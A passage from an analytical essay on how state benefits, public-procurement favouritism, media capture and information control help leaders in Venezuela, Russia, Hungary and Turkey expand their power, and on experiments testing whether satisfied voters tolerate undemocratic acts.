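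It is less clear how the signers lost their jobs. Some may have resigned because they couldn't stand working for the government. In the team's 2008 survey, 24 percent of those who had changed jobs after a layoff blamed the layoff on their political opinions. But only 13 percent of the 1,248 respondents had changed jobs, so that figure is based on very few people.

Hsieh and colleagues also model the decision to sign. Person $i$ signs when

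$$T_i > \pi P$$

where $T_i$ is how much she dislikes Chávez, $P$ is the punishment for signing, and $\pi$ is the chance that he wins the recall vote and stays in power to inflict it. Many people signed despite the warnings, which makes sense if they thought he would probably lose. Once he had won, anyone thinking of opposing him publicly had to assume a higher $\pi$. The punishments came too late to explain his victory in the recall vote, but they showed people what the next signature might cost.

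Under Maduro, more families depended on the state for food. From 2016 local committees sold subsidized boxes of groceries, and in 2017 the government introduced the "fatherland card", an identity card with a scannable code that people used to claim benefits. During the 2018 presidential election, the ruling party put up stands near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned. A scan recorded only that the holder had come, not how they had voted, much as a Hungarian mayor could know who had turned out. But a hungry family might not have trusted that their vote was secret. Rodríguez's study of the rerun election in Barinas suggests that officials did use food packages to influence elections.

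### Pressure at work in Russia

Employers, including private firms, can apply the same pressure. In *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election and found that just under a quarter of employers had tried to mobilize their workers politically. Firms vulnerable to the state, for instance because they depended on it financially, were the most likely to do so. Officials could harm these firms, which could in turn punish their workers.

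Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi argue that employers probably deliver votes more effectively than party activists or local officials. This is plausible, since a manager sees his workers every day and controls their pay, whereas an activist may visit once before an election to hand out groceries. According to *Vote Mobilization at Work*, mobilizing workers through their employers gets them to the polls but loses support among the wider public, who mostly disapprove. Free media make the practice less common because the public is more likely to hear about it. A leader who already controls the press can therefore pressure workers with less risk of losing public support.

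Such pressure may help explain how Putin consolidated power during the boom. *Electoral Mobilization and Authoritarian Elections* argues that mobilizing groups who depended on the state was a key part of Russia's move towards dominant-party rule between 2000 and 2004. Incomes were rising in those years, so the ruling party's election results may partly reflect voters' dependence on the state as well as their satisfaction with the economy.

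### Water tanks and business grants

If insecurity gives officials their hold over people, making people more secure should weaken it. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested this in Brazil's drought-prone northeast by building household cisterns, which store rainwater or water from tanker trucks, for randomly chosen families. IDP's *Is vulnerability a determining factor in clientelism?* reports a sample of 615 families with cisterns and 693 without.

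Families with cisterns asked politicians for fewer private favours. Bobonis and colleagues explain that the effect was strongest among people who were likely to be in clientelist relationships already, and who therefore had the most to gain from independence. They also used variation in rainfall as a second test, since a wet year makes farming families more secure without any help from a politician. Other researchers later re-examined the work and, according to Bobonis and colleagues, confirmed that the results could be reproduced.

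In 2008 Uganda's government invited groups of young people to apply for grants to start businesses, and chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups by lottery. Members received nearly $400 each. Four years later the programme had raised their employment by 17 percent and their earnings by 38 percent. *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala 2018) found that, contrary to the idea that benefits buy support, recipients were no more likely than members of the other eligible groups to support the ruling party. They campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition.

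Blattman and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of their article that financial independence had freed poor people to express their views, because they relied less on patronage. The published article lists this as one of several possible explanations. Recipients may also not have credited the ruling party with the grants, or working in groups may have changed their politics. The lottery makes it fairly certain that the grants did not win the government votes, but it can't show which explanation is right.

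### Benefits that free people and benefits that bind them

A small benefit that must be renewed regularly can give an official more power over the recipient than a large one granted once. A mayor can refuse to renew someone's public-works job after an election, but can't easily take back a cistern already installed in a yard or a grant a family has spent on sewing machines. Hungary's rural housing grants, which banks awarded under published rules, probably gave officials less power over recipients than public works did, even though the grants were worth far more to each family.

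Pardelli and Peveri (2025) argue in *State Capacity, Informality, and Clientelism* that stricter enforcement of labour law can weaken clientelism. A worker whose employer can't dismiss her at will has less reason to do as he asks on election day.

On this reasoning, growth may make people grateful to a leader, but it also gives them other ways to earn a living, which makes threats to their jobs and benefits less frightening. The second effect depends on whether the new jobs are outside the government's control. In *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2021), Rosenfeld describes how authoritarian governments pursuing development employ large parts of the middle class in state administration, public services and state companies. People in these jobs can get richer and still depend on the government for their living.

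Rosenfeld's *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy* (2020) uses employment histories from 27 post-communist countries and finds that under autocracy, a career in the state sector lowers support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because people who already like a regime may also be more willing to work for it. But her explanation doesn't require anyone to threaten these professionals. According to Democracy Paradox's *Middle Class Support for Autocracies* (2021), she argues that they see democratization as full of risk and uncertainty because their status and position come from the state. A hospital administrator, for example, may sincerely prefer that things stay as they are, even if no official has ever mentioned her vote to her.

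## State contracts and the loyalty of business owners

A business owner who depends on state contracts can lose his income for disloyalty, much as a villager employed on public works can. The leader has more to fear from the owner, though, because an owner who changes sides can fund a rival's campaign, turn a television station against the government or move his money abroad, while a villager takes away only one vote. There are also few enough big owners for a leader to deal with each of them personally.

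Contracts can keep these owners loyal and help the leader hold on to power, in a cycle:

1. A ministry or town hall gives a friendly firm a contract with little or no competition.
2. The firm charges more than it could have in an open contest.
3. The owner spends part of the profit on something the leader needs, such as party donations or a newspaper.
4. The leader's party gains an advantage at the next election.
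5. The new majority appoints friendly auditors and judges or loosens the procurement rules, which makes the next contract easier to award.

The contracts contribute to executive aggrandizement in the last step. In Hungary, for example, Orbán's majority appointed a former Fidesz member of parliament with no auditing experience to head the State Audit Office for 12 years.

### How researchers traced the contracts in Hungary

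Proving that an official rigged a particular tender is hard, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of tenders. *Grand corruption and government change* (Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, 2019) uses the changes of government in Hungary and the United Kingdom in May 2010. If officials award contracts fairly, a new government should make little difference to which firms win, unless it changes what the state buys.

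One study covered about 21,000 central government contracts from 2009 to 2012. It used each firm's earlier record and the spending in its main market to predict how much the firm would win. It then picked out firms that won more than predicted under one government and less under the other, and checked whether they tended to win in suspicious conditions, such as a single bid, a very short deadline or specifications that seemed to describe one company's product.

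Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas conclude that favoured firms held 50 to 60 percent of the Hungarian market and about 10 percent of the British one. The gap depends heavily on the check for suspicious conditions, because the shares of firms whose fortunes changed with the government were much closer, at 66 percent in Hungary and 56 percent in Britain. They also seem to have counted all such firms in Hungary, where the group as a whole fitted the pattern of favouritism, but only the individually suspicious ones in Britain. The real difference may therefore be smaller than they report.

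The Hungarian figure also combines firms that prospered under Orbán with firms that prospered under the left-wing government before him. That government had also favored its friends in business, and they had not kept it in power. But Orbán also took control of the bodies that might have investigated such favoritism.

Toth and Hajdu (2018), in *Cronyism in Hungary*, followed four men close to Orbán: his son-in-law István Tiborcz, his old friend Lajos Simicska, and the businessmen Lőrinc Mészáros and István Garancsi. One of their measures compares the price that officials estimated before a tender, $P^*$, with the price in the final contract, $P$:

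$$\text{relative price drop} = \frac{P^* - P}{P} \times 100$$

If officials expect a road to cost 121 million forints and a firm builds it for 100 million, the drop is 21 percent. A drop near zero suggests that the winner knew the estimate and expected no serious competition. These were the median drops in construction tenders between 2010 and 2016:

| Type of tender | Median price drop |
|---|---|
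| At least six bidders and no signs of corruption risk | 21% |
| Won by one of two multinational builders, Strabag or Swietelsky, on its own | 5.8% |
| Won by firms of the four insiders | 0.5% |
| One bidder and the highest corruption risk | About 0% |

A small drop could also mean that officials had estimated the cost well, but it would be odd if they did so mainly when the prime minister's circle won. The pattern varied among the four men. Across all types of tender, the median drop was 0.1 percent for Mészáros's firms and 5.9 percent for Garancsi's, though each figure comes from fewer than 30 tenders.

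The four insiders' share of total contract value rose from 0.8 percent in 2010 to 11.8 percent in 2013 and fell to 1.3 percent in 2016, so they never dominated procurement by themselves. Orbán's wider circle did better for longer. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarizing a Financial Times investigation, 13 associates won contracts worth an average of €1.8 billion a year while he was in office, compared with €121 million a year in the five years before.

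### Advertising in return for coverage

Newspaper owners can repay a government with favourable coverage. The government can reward them with advertising from state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, though these firms might have commercial reasons to prefer a particular paper. In a draft of *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2017) separated favours from commercial choice by comparing state firms with private advertisers, who also want to reach customers. They focused on times when an outlet's owner, or his relationship with Orbán, changed faster than its audience could have.

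In 2011 Simicska's business group bought Metropol, a free tabloid. Within a month, the share of state firms' newspaper advertising that went to Metropol rose from 20 to 50 percent, while the share of private firms' advertising that went to it stayed low. The group had also bought several billboard companies in 2009, and after Orbán won in 2010, the share of state firms' billboard advertising that went to them rose from 30 to more than 80 percent. Billboards carry no journalism, so ministers could not have been using this advertising to reward conservative journalism. Fidesz also placed more of its campaign posters on Simicska's billboards than private advertisers' choices would predict, and other parties placed fewer.

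In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out publicly, and state firms cut the share of newspaper advertising they gave to Simicska's two dailies from 60 to 20 percent. Private advertisers' allocations changed little. One of the dailies, Magyar Nemzet, then began to cover government corruption scandals about as often as its left-wing rival. After a firm connected to the central bank governor's cousin bought Origo, a leading news site, in 2016, state advertising there went up and coverage of corruption went down.

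Magyar Nemzet's change of tone doesn't prove that advertising had bought its earlier silence, because Simicska was now angry with Orbán as well as poorer. Szeidl and Szucs (2021) use a statistical model to separate owners' political views from the exchange of favours, and find that both mattered. They also find that targeted advertising encourages pro-government investors to buy media companies by making those companies more profitable for them, so it can influence who owns the press as well as what a given owner prints.

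### Why European money suited this system

Hungary received more European Union funding per person than any other member state. Kelemen (2026) argues in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* that Orbán used this money to enrich his family and friends and to sustain his patronage network. Fazekas estimates in *Quality of government and institutionalised grand corruption in public procurement* that EU funds increased the value of contracts awarded to favoured firms in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia by up to 1.21 percent of GDP.

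For a government, this money has some of the advantages of oil revenue. Taxpayers in other countries provide much of it, so voters at home have less reason to resent an overpriced project. Tiborcz's company, Elios, won 19 street-lighting tenders in a short period and was the only bidder for at least eight of them. Some of its lamps cost 56 percent more than usual. The EU's anti-fraud office found serious irregularities.

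European money also came with rules. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas explain that an EU directive fixed much of procurement law, so Hungarian politicians had little room to change it and influenced individual tenders instead. One official told them that a ministry had chosen his agency's procurement adviser, who then wrote the specifications to fit one company. He said no one at the agency noticed until that company won. The rules did not prevent this, but the EU could withhold the money, as it began to do at the end of 2022. Foreigners can put similar pressure on a government funded by oil only if they stop buying the oil.

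### Turkey's changing law and its contractors' newspapers

Turkey was only a candidate for EU membership, so its government could rewrite the procurement law. In an interview with Armstrong, *Esra Gürakar on cronyism in public procurement in Turkey*, the academic Esra Gürakar explained that the AKP inherited this law as one of the reforms after the 2001 crisis, tried to postpone it, and amended it more than 150 times when that failed.

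Gürakar and Bircan (2016), in *Redistribution or Crony Capitalism?*, analysed 49,355 high-value contracts from 2004 to 2011. In that period the amendments brought more contracts under less competitive procedures, and firms with AKP connections got higher prices than other firms. *Political Connections and Public Procurement in Turkey* (2016) finds that, in the 17,937 construction contracts, connected firms were more likely to win when the procedure was less competitive. This is what one would expect if the amendments were meant to help connected firms, but one can't tell from the figures what legislators intended.

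Gürakar also found that about three-quarters of contracts in AKP-run municipalities went to politically connected firms. In İzmir, which the opposition CHP ran, around half went to firms with CHP connections. Officials there told her they had no alternative because the government's rules put firms outside the AKP at a disadvantage. Whether or not that excuse is fair, the CHP was also favouring its business allies, though it had far less money to distribute and could not change national law.

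Kutlay and Yıldırım (2024), in *Authoritarian populist turn and market capture*, collected 867,260 contracts from September 2010 to December 2019. They measured competition with the "effective number of companies", which counts firms according to how evenly they share the money. If $s_i$ is the share that firm $i$ receives, it is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

In Turkey, the effective number of firms winning state contracts fell by roughly 30 percent between 2011 and 2018 among the larger contracts, and by similar amounts among smaller ones. This measure is 10 when ten firms have equal shares, but only 1.2 when one firm has 91 percent and the other nine have 1 percent each. Over the whole period, bargain tenders, in which officials negotiate with selected firms, grew from less than 15 to more than 25 percent of the total value of contracts.

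Eight pro-government companies increased their share from 1.5 percent in 2010 to 8.3 percent in 2017. Kutlay and Yıldırım chose these eight partly because opposition parties had accused them of being close to the government, and such accusations tend to follow big contracts. A few large railway and road projects also account for much of the rise. But the overall decline in competition doesn't depend on how they chose the eight. Their figures may leave out some important deals, because the government exempted projects such as Istanbul's new airport from the procurement law.

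Several of these companies own newspapers and television stations. Deveci's *Is state money also behind the new 'pool'?* reports that the Çalık group bought the Sabah newspaper and the ATV channel in 2008 with loans from two state banks. Çalık sold them in 2013 to Kalyon, a construction group. Media Ownership Monitor's *Media Companies* lists the new airport among Kalyon's projects. In 2018 Demirören, an energy and construction group, paid $916 million for the newspaper Hürriyet, the broadcaster CNN Türk and the rest of the Doğan group's media. A state bank reportedly lent it $675 million. The Reuters Institute reports that the outlets then dismissed several experienced journalists and became pro-government.

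An owner who borrows from a state bank to buy a television station needs the government's goodwill long after the purchase. Daily Sabah (2021) reported that by October 2021 Demirören was in talks to restructure about $2 billion of loans, including some for its media companies. A station that loses money can still be worth owning if it protects the group's contracts and credit.

### Threats in place of contracts

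Putin faced owners who had become rich before he took office, so he needed to control an existing business class more than to create a loyal one. In July 2000 he met about twenty leading businessmen, known as oligarchs, at the Kremlin. By most accounts he offered them an unwritten deal that let them keep what they had acquired in the 1990s if they stayed out of politics. They already knew they might be punished for refusing, because a month earlier prosecutors had jailed Vladimir Gusinsky, the owner of NTV, a television network critical of the government. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the authorities had used his detention to pressure him into selling his media company to Gazprom.

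Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos and was Russia's richest man, funded opposition parties. Armed agents arrested him in October 2003, six weeks before a parliamentary election. The state demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. In 2005 a court sentenced Khodorkovsky to nine years in prison for fraud and tax evasion.

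Political donations were probably not the only reason for Khodorkovsky's prosecution. He had also lobbied against higher oil taxes and discussed selling a stake in Yukos to an American company, and the Kremlin wanted more control over oil. Other owners could see that it was safer to avoid all of these offences, even without knowing which had mattered most, so the state had to prosecute only one man to warn the rest.

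### When owners change sides

Rewards and threats work in the same way on an owner who is deciding whether to break with a leader. Suppose she puts his chance of winning the next election at $p$. If he wins, she earns $c$ from contracts by staying loyal, or loses $f$ to tax inspectors and prosecutors if she has broken with him. If he loses, she gains $d$ from having left in time. She should stay loyal if

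$$p(c + f) > (1-p)d$$

Suppose a business owner's state contracts are worth 100 to her if the leader survives, and leaving in time is worth 50 if the leader falls. If she faces no punishment for leaving, she stays as long as she thinks the leader has more than a one-in-three chance of survival. If money runs short and her contracts shrink to 50, she needs better than even odds. A threat to take 50 from her if she leaves and the leader survives would bring the threshold back to one in three, so a leader who can no longer pay has a reason to become more repressive.

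Both incentives weaken as owners start to expect a change of government. Each owner who publicly abandons the leader also makes the leader look more likely to lose, which encourages others to do the same. Those who owe their fortunes to rigged tenders may stay loyal to the end, because a new government would investigate them however early they defected. Kelemen wrote a few days after Orbán's defeat in April 2026 that many of his associates would probably flee.

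Quarrels between insiders can break the arrangement even while the leader is strong. Simicska, whose construction company Közgép had become the largest recipient of government contracts, fell out with Orbán less than a year after Fidesz won another two-thirds majority. Officials then suddenly found irregularities in Közgép's contracts and barred it from public tenders for three years. Orbán's allies built up new media companies under several owners who had no close business ties with one another. Szeidl and Szucs compare this to divide and rule, since no single owner could again take most of the friendly press with him.

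### What the public got out of it

Most citizens received at most a road from these contracts, and many overpaid for it through their taxes, so payments to owners can't have made the public grateful in the way a pension might. Turkey is a partial exception, because Esen and Gumuscu found that favoured businesses funded charities that gave aid to the poor. Gürakar adds that voters there came to see public services as charity from the party rather than something their taxes had paid for.

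Elsewhere the main effect was to deprive the opposition of money and publicity. In Russia's December 2003 election, held while Khodorkovsky was in jail, the two main liberal parties both narrowly missed the 5 percent of votes they needed to win seats from party lists. They had other weaknesses, so his arrest may not have made the difference. But a party without a rich backer or a friendly television network has trouble reaching voters who might have objected to the president's actions, and if those voters stay silent, they can appear to accept what he is doing.

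Independent owners would not necessarily have resisted a power grab. Russia's oligarchs used their money and television stations to help Yeltsin win re-election in 1996, largely to protect their own property. Simicska served Orbán's interests for years before he opposed him. Still, Messing and Durst found that some of the poor Hungarian places that voted against Fidesz in 2026 had local entrepreneurs who didn't depend on the mayor. Loyal owners also can't guarantee a leader's re-election. Orbán's friends still controlled most of Hungary's media, but he lost the national election by enough to give his opponents two-thirds of the seats.

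## Whether satisfied citizens tolerate the removal of checks

Most voters, unlike business owners with state contracts, have nothing personal to lose by opposing a leader. Benefits can therefore win their consent to a power grab only by making them mind it less. The evidence from Russia, Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela is mostly about whether benefits win votes, which doesn't establish whether they make voters more tolerant of a power grab. Researchers have tried to separate support from tolerance by surveying satisfied citizens and by asking people to choose between imaginary candidates or countries.

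### Competent candidates who break the rules

Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, used conjoint experiments, in which people judge candidates whose features vary at random. About 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea each saw ten pairs of candidates and rated their support for each candidate from 1 to 5. Some candidates took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to ignore rulings by judges appointed by opposing parties or to cut polling stations in areas that supported those parties. Each candidate also had a good, neutral or bad reputation for handling the economy and another for fighting corruption, and Frederiksen combined the two into a five-step scale of competence.

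The analysis uses this equation:

$$\text{support} = \alpha + \beta_1 U + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 (U \times C)$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the candidate took an undemocratic position and 0 if not, and $C$ is competence. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the penalty for the undemocratic position, and $\beta_2$ is the reward for competence. If competence made voters more tolerant, $\beta_3$ would be positive, because the penalty would shrink as competence rose.

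Frederiksen found that respondents penalized undemocratic behavior and rewarded competence, but he found no sign that competence reduced the penalty. The table shows the average ratings implied by his pooled results for the five countries, using the equation without $\beta_3$.

| Candidate's competence | Democratic position | Undemocratic position |
|---|---|---|
| Very competent | 3.03 | 2.88 |
| Competent | 2.86 | 2.71 |
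| Average | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| Incompetent | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| Very incompetent | 2.47 | 2.32 |

Taking an undemocratic position lowers every candidate's score by 0.15 points. A very competent candidate who takes one still scores 2.88, compared with 2.72 for a democratic candidate of average competence and 2.47 for a very incompetent democratic one. He scores lower only than democratic candidates who are about as competent as he is. When the penalty is allowed to vary with competence, it is 0.11 for very incompetent candidates, 0.15 for average ones and 0.18 for very competent ones, so if anything voters were slightly harder on competent candidates.

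The relative size of the two effects differs between countries. In South Korea, an undemocratic position lowered scores by 0.06 points and being very competent raised them by 0.39, whereas in the United States the figures were 0.20 and 0.27. All of these effects are small on a five-point scale.

Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023), in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, rewrote the main analysis from scratch in different software and got the same results. The results also held when they dropped inattentive respondents or the fastest and slowest ones. They worked from Frederiksen's processed data, so this confirms his calculations but doesn't show that a new sample of people would answer the same way.

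A leader who gains votes by running the economy well can stay in power without persuading anyone that his attacks on the courts are acceptable. But his economic record should help him much less when people vote on his powers alone, as in Venezuela's 2007 referendum, than when they have to judge the whole candidate.

### Satisfied Latin Americans

*Delegating Away Democracy* (Singer 2018) starts from theories that make different predictions about satisfied citizens. According to theories of democratic legitimacy, people who think the government is well run and represents their interests are likely to defend the democratic system as it stands. In principal-agent theory, voters are like an employer and the president is like an employee. An employer who trusts an employee has less reason to pay for supervision, so satisfied voters may see courts and legislatures as obstacles to a president who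 is doing what they want.

Singer used the AmericasBarometer, a regular series of opinion surveys across the Americas. He found that Latin Americans who were satisfied with the economy and with their president were more willing to accept greater presidential power. This appears to contradict Frederiksen, since good performance does go with tolerance here.

Satisfied people may be more willing to accept an increase in presidential power because something else makes them both satisfied and tolerant. For example, people who like a president for other reasons also tend to see the economy more favourably. Suppose that half of the president's committed supporters would accept more power for him, compared with a fifth of everyone else, and that satisfaction with the economy makes no difference in either group. If 80 percent of satisfied people and 20 percent of dissatisfied people are committed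 supporters, then 44 percent of satisfied people will accept more presidential power, compared with 26 percent of dissatisfied people. Frederiksen avoided this problem by assigning competence at random.

Singer may also have picked up a real effect that Frederiksen's experiment could not. Someone whose income has risen for six years under the same president may have reason to trust him with extra power, and may think he needs it to keep her income rising. Frederiksen's respondents had neither reason, because they only read that an imaginary candidate was good at handling the economy, and nothing connected his undemocratic position to that skill. To test for this effect, researchers would need to follow people whose incomes rose for reasons unrelated to politics and see whether their views on presidential power changed.

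### The price of free elections

In other experiments, researchers leave politicians out and ask people what kind of country they would like to live in. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, showed seven pairs of imaginary societies to 2,000 people in each of three countries, Brazil, France and the United States. The societies differed in whether they had free elections, whether they had public health insurance, how unequal they were, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, how rich the country was, and how much the respondent would earn there.

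The design puts a price on elections by comparing how much each feature changes people's ratings of a society:

$$\text{price of free elections} = \frac{\text{effect of having free elections}}{\text{effect of an income gain equal to the national average}}$$

Among Americans, free elections had about 2.2 times the effect of a gain equal to the average American income. The average American respondent would therefore want an extra 219 percent of that average to accept a society without free elections. The equivalent figures were 168 percent in Brazil and 236 percent in France. Gains of this size would roughly triple an average income.

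These prices are extrapolated far beyond the incomes in the experiment, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average. Nobody had to decide whether to give up elections for three times as much money. Adserà and colleagues assume that each extra dollar counts as much as the last. If extra money matters less to people as they get richer, the true price is higher.

About three-quarters of respondents would choose a democratic society over an undemocratic one if the two were otherwise identical. Most of the others opposed democracy only weakly. Adserà and colleagues estimate that a majority would choose the undemocratic society only if personal and national incomes both rose by about 400 percent in Brazil and France and 500 percent in the United States.

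A slight majority of French people would prefer an undemocratic society with public health insurance, where effort mattered more than connections, to a democratic society with neither, even if their income were no higher. Brazilians and Americans would still choose the democratic society.

Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, extended the method to eight countries. Respondents in all of them valued income about equally, but the amount they would accept to give up free elections varied widely. The average respondent in urban China would accept between a quarter and a third of the country's average income, depending on the estimate, while the average American would want two to three times the US average. Chinese respondents have no experience of choosing a national government, and some may have been wary of saying they would like to.

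The study also found that people valued free elections about equally whatever income the experiment gave them, but valued extra money less at higher incomes. It therefore takes more money to get a richer person to accept the loss of free elections. If so, a leader whose policies make people richer also increases the amount of cash he would have to pay them to accept it.

### Parts of democracy that people give up more easily

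Adserà and colleagues (2023) think their results count against the usual account of democratic backsliding. If a strong majority refuses to live without free elections, they argue, a leader should find it hard to attack central democratic institutions without losing his voters. But their experiment offered people a society with no free elections, which leaders who expand their power rarely propose. Orbán held elections throughout his 16 years in power and lost the last one.

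In *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*, Bordeleau (2025) used a conjoint experiment in Australia, Canada and Britain to test how willing people were to trade each of five dimensions of democracy for a stronger economy and less crime. People were least willing to compromise on elections and political rights, and more open to giving up the mechanisms that hold a government accountable.

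Studies in other regions have found the same order. Chu, Williamson and Yeung found that people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States consistently put free and fair elections ahead of civil liberties and of checks and balances. *Elections Without Constraints?*, based on more than 35,000 respondents in 32 countries, reports that citizens care less about constraints on the executive than about elections. In a Hungarian experiment described in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How democratically elected politicians get away with autocratizing*, candidates lost about 8 percent of the vote for violating electoral fairness and 4 to 6 percent for violating civil liberties or checks and balances.

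Benefits therefore have the best chance of buying consent to the changes most often made by leaders who expand their own power. The low price has two possible explanations. People may understand what a constitutional court does and still prefer the money, or they may not see how the court protects the things they care about. Someone who would never sell her right to a fair election might accept a weaker court without realizing that the court stops the government from rewriting the election law in its own favour, and a leader could exploit that misunderstanding.

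### Power for whom

Voters who accept a stronger presidency may also be thinking only of the current president. In *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt tested this in Turkey with voters whose views on the constitution they already knew. They varied what these voters believed about who was likely to win the first presidential election after the referendum on the new presidency.

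Voters on both sides changed their minds about the constitution according to who they thought would win, which Şaşmaz and colleagues call "elastic support". People like a strong presidency when their own candidate will hold it, but worry about it when the other side might. Views changed more among people who felt more distant from the other camp or who worried about how the economy would be managed after Erdoğan.

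Only the result about economic worry bears on material benefits. It fits Svolik's trade-off, and such worry can help a leader even after his own record has deteriorated. But the experiment varied only the expected winner. People who worried about the economy may have differed from others in ways that also affected their answers, so this result is a correlation, like Singer's.

Elastic support also gives a leader a reason to look unbeatable. If his supporters expect him to win the next several elections, they have little cause to worry about who will inherit his powers. A booming economy could therefore make them more tolerant of those powers by making his defeat seem unlikely, even if they felt no gratitude to him for the growth.

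### Violations that voters have to recognize

In all these experiments, the researchers told people outright about the undemocratic feature, for example that a country had no free elections or that a candidate wanted to ignore certain judges, and nobody disputed it. In real life, governments give their own explanations for such changes. Turks who voted in the 2010 referendum had to work out whether enlarging the Constitutional Court would make it more representative or more obedient to the government. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, studies how people's political views can affect whether they see an act as undemocratic.

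Satisfaction with the economy might work in a similar way. Suppose that voters take 0.15 points off a candidate's rating whenever they recognize a violation, as in Frederiksen's experiment, but that satisfied voters give the government the benefit of the doubt half the time. Their average penalty would be 0.075 points, so they would look twice as tolerant as other voters even though they disliked attacks on democracy just as much. Frederiksen's experiment would not detect this effect, because its plain descriptions of the violations left respondents little to interpret.

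Hypothetical choices also have no real consequences. People can reject an imaginary fortune to show their principles, which overstates how much they value checks, or accept it because no real court will close, which understates it. There is no good way to tell which error is larger. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that people value elections more than other checks, are more trustworthy than a dollar estimate, because both sides of the comparison are equally hypothetical.

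People's reactions to real governments do not always match their reactions in experiments. In *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, Frederiksen (2021) used data from 43 countries and found that citizens of young democracies punish governments for violating democratic principles but citizens of old democracies do not. Yet in his later experiments, the largest penalties came from Americans and Britons, who live in two of the oldest democracies in the sample. The studies measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. One possible reason for the difference is that people who have only lived in a stable democracy are slow to recognize a threat to it, and react strongly only when someone describes it explicitly.

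## Media control and polarization as rival explanations

In experiments, people read a plain description of what a candidate has done. But real voters often learn about the economy and the courts from television stations that the leader or his friends control. They may support him because the news has persuaded them, rightly or not, that he runs the economy well. Or they may fear the other political camp enough to support him even through a recession. If either explanation is right, benefits could accompany a power grab without doing much to make people accept it.

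The three explanations predict different patterns of support. If controlled news produces support, it should be lower among people with access to independent news than among others with the same income. If fear of the other camp produces support, supporters of different parties should judge the same economy differently, and benefits should change few people's minds. If benefits produce support, it should rise most among the people who receive them, regardless of what news they watch or which party they supported before.

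### How a bad manager can look like a good one

Guriev and Treisman (2018), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that leaders such as Chávez, Putin, Orbán and Correa stayed in power mainly by manipulating information, not by terrorizing people. They call this informational autocracy and explain it with a simple game:

1. The leader is either competent or incompetent. A small "informed elite" knows which, but the public doesn't.
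2. Living standards are higher on average under a competent leader. Outside conditions also affect them, so people can't judge him by their incomes alone.
3. Members of the elite can tell the public what they know. The leader can censor them or pay them to keep quiet, and he can put out propaganda that blames bad results on events abroad.
4. Censorship and payments use up money that he could have spent on raising living standards.
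5. If the public concludes that he is incompetent, it overthrows him.

An incompetent leader can survive by silencing the elite if it is small enough. Guriev and Treisman think the elite is usually too large for this in highly developed countries, and that repression is cheaper in very poor ones.

Benefits still matter in this theory, but people treat a higher income as evidence about the leader, not as payment for something they have given up. A voter who thinks Orbán is a good manager because her wages have risen hasn't agreed to give up anything in return. Propaganda has limits. Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* presents a related model in which an incompetent ruler's reputation can grow even while living standards fall, but he survives only if economic shocks are not too large.

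To test the theory, they looked for a gap in opinion between the elite and everyone else in the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government in democracies, but tend to be more critical of it in authoritarian states, where they are also more aware of censorship. This fits the theory, but highly educated people might also care more about press freedom or depend less on state benefits. The poll doesn't show what less educated people would think if they had the same information.

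### Credit and blame on Russian television

A government can hide a scandal more easily than a rise in the price of bread. *Whom to Blame?* (Chmel, Mavletova and Mitrokhina, 2021) summarizes the argument of Rozenas and Stukal, who think this is why controlled media frame bad economic news instead of suppressing it. They found that Russian economic news was more likely to mention Putin when its tone was positive.

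Russian television steered blame away from the government during two currency and banking crises. The Moscow Times' *Economic Crisis Will Not Be Televised* reports that in 2008 Russian channels ignored or played down the country's own troubles while reporting bluntly on the turmoil in the United States. An anonymous Kremlin spokesman acknowledged that the coverage might not match reality. On 6 October 2014 the rouble fell to a new low of 40 to the dollar, and the two main state channels left it out of their main evening bulletins. The Moscow Times' *Putin Stance on Ruble Crisis Echoed by Russian State Media* reports that when the presenter Dmitry Kiselyov did discuss the rouble, he blamed the world economy, the war in Ukraine and Western sanctions, without mentioning government policy.

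None of this shows that viewers believed it. Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev point out in *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion?* that researchers had documented these techniques without knowing whether they changed anyone's attitudes. Rosenfeld's surveys give some reason to doubt that they did, since the Russians surveyed noticed the slump and punished the ruling party for it.

Researchers test whether news changes votes by comparing places that can receive different channels. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya did this in Russia and found that access to an opposition channel reduced support for the government. A more detailed test is possible in Venezuela, because Chávez took a popular channel off the air on a date fixed twenty years earlier.

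### What happened after RCTV went off the air

RCTV was Venezuela's most-watched television station, and its coverage was critical of Chávez. Its licence expired on 27 May 2007, and that night a pro-government channel, TVES, took over its channel number and transmitters. Globovisión was the only opposition station left, and viewers without cable could receive it only around Caracas and Valencia.

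*Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* (Knight and Tribin, 2019) compares places that could receive Globovisión's signal with places that couldn't, before and after the closure. It uses audience ratings from four metropolitan areas, annual opinion surveys from 2005 to 2011, and the results of five national votes.

| | Areas with Globovisión's signal | Areas without it |
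|---|---|---|
| Fall in opposition news watched per household without cable | 75 minutes a week | 102 minutes a week |
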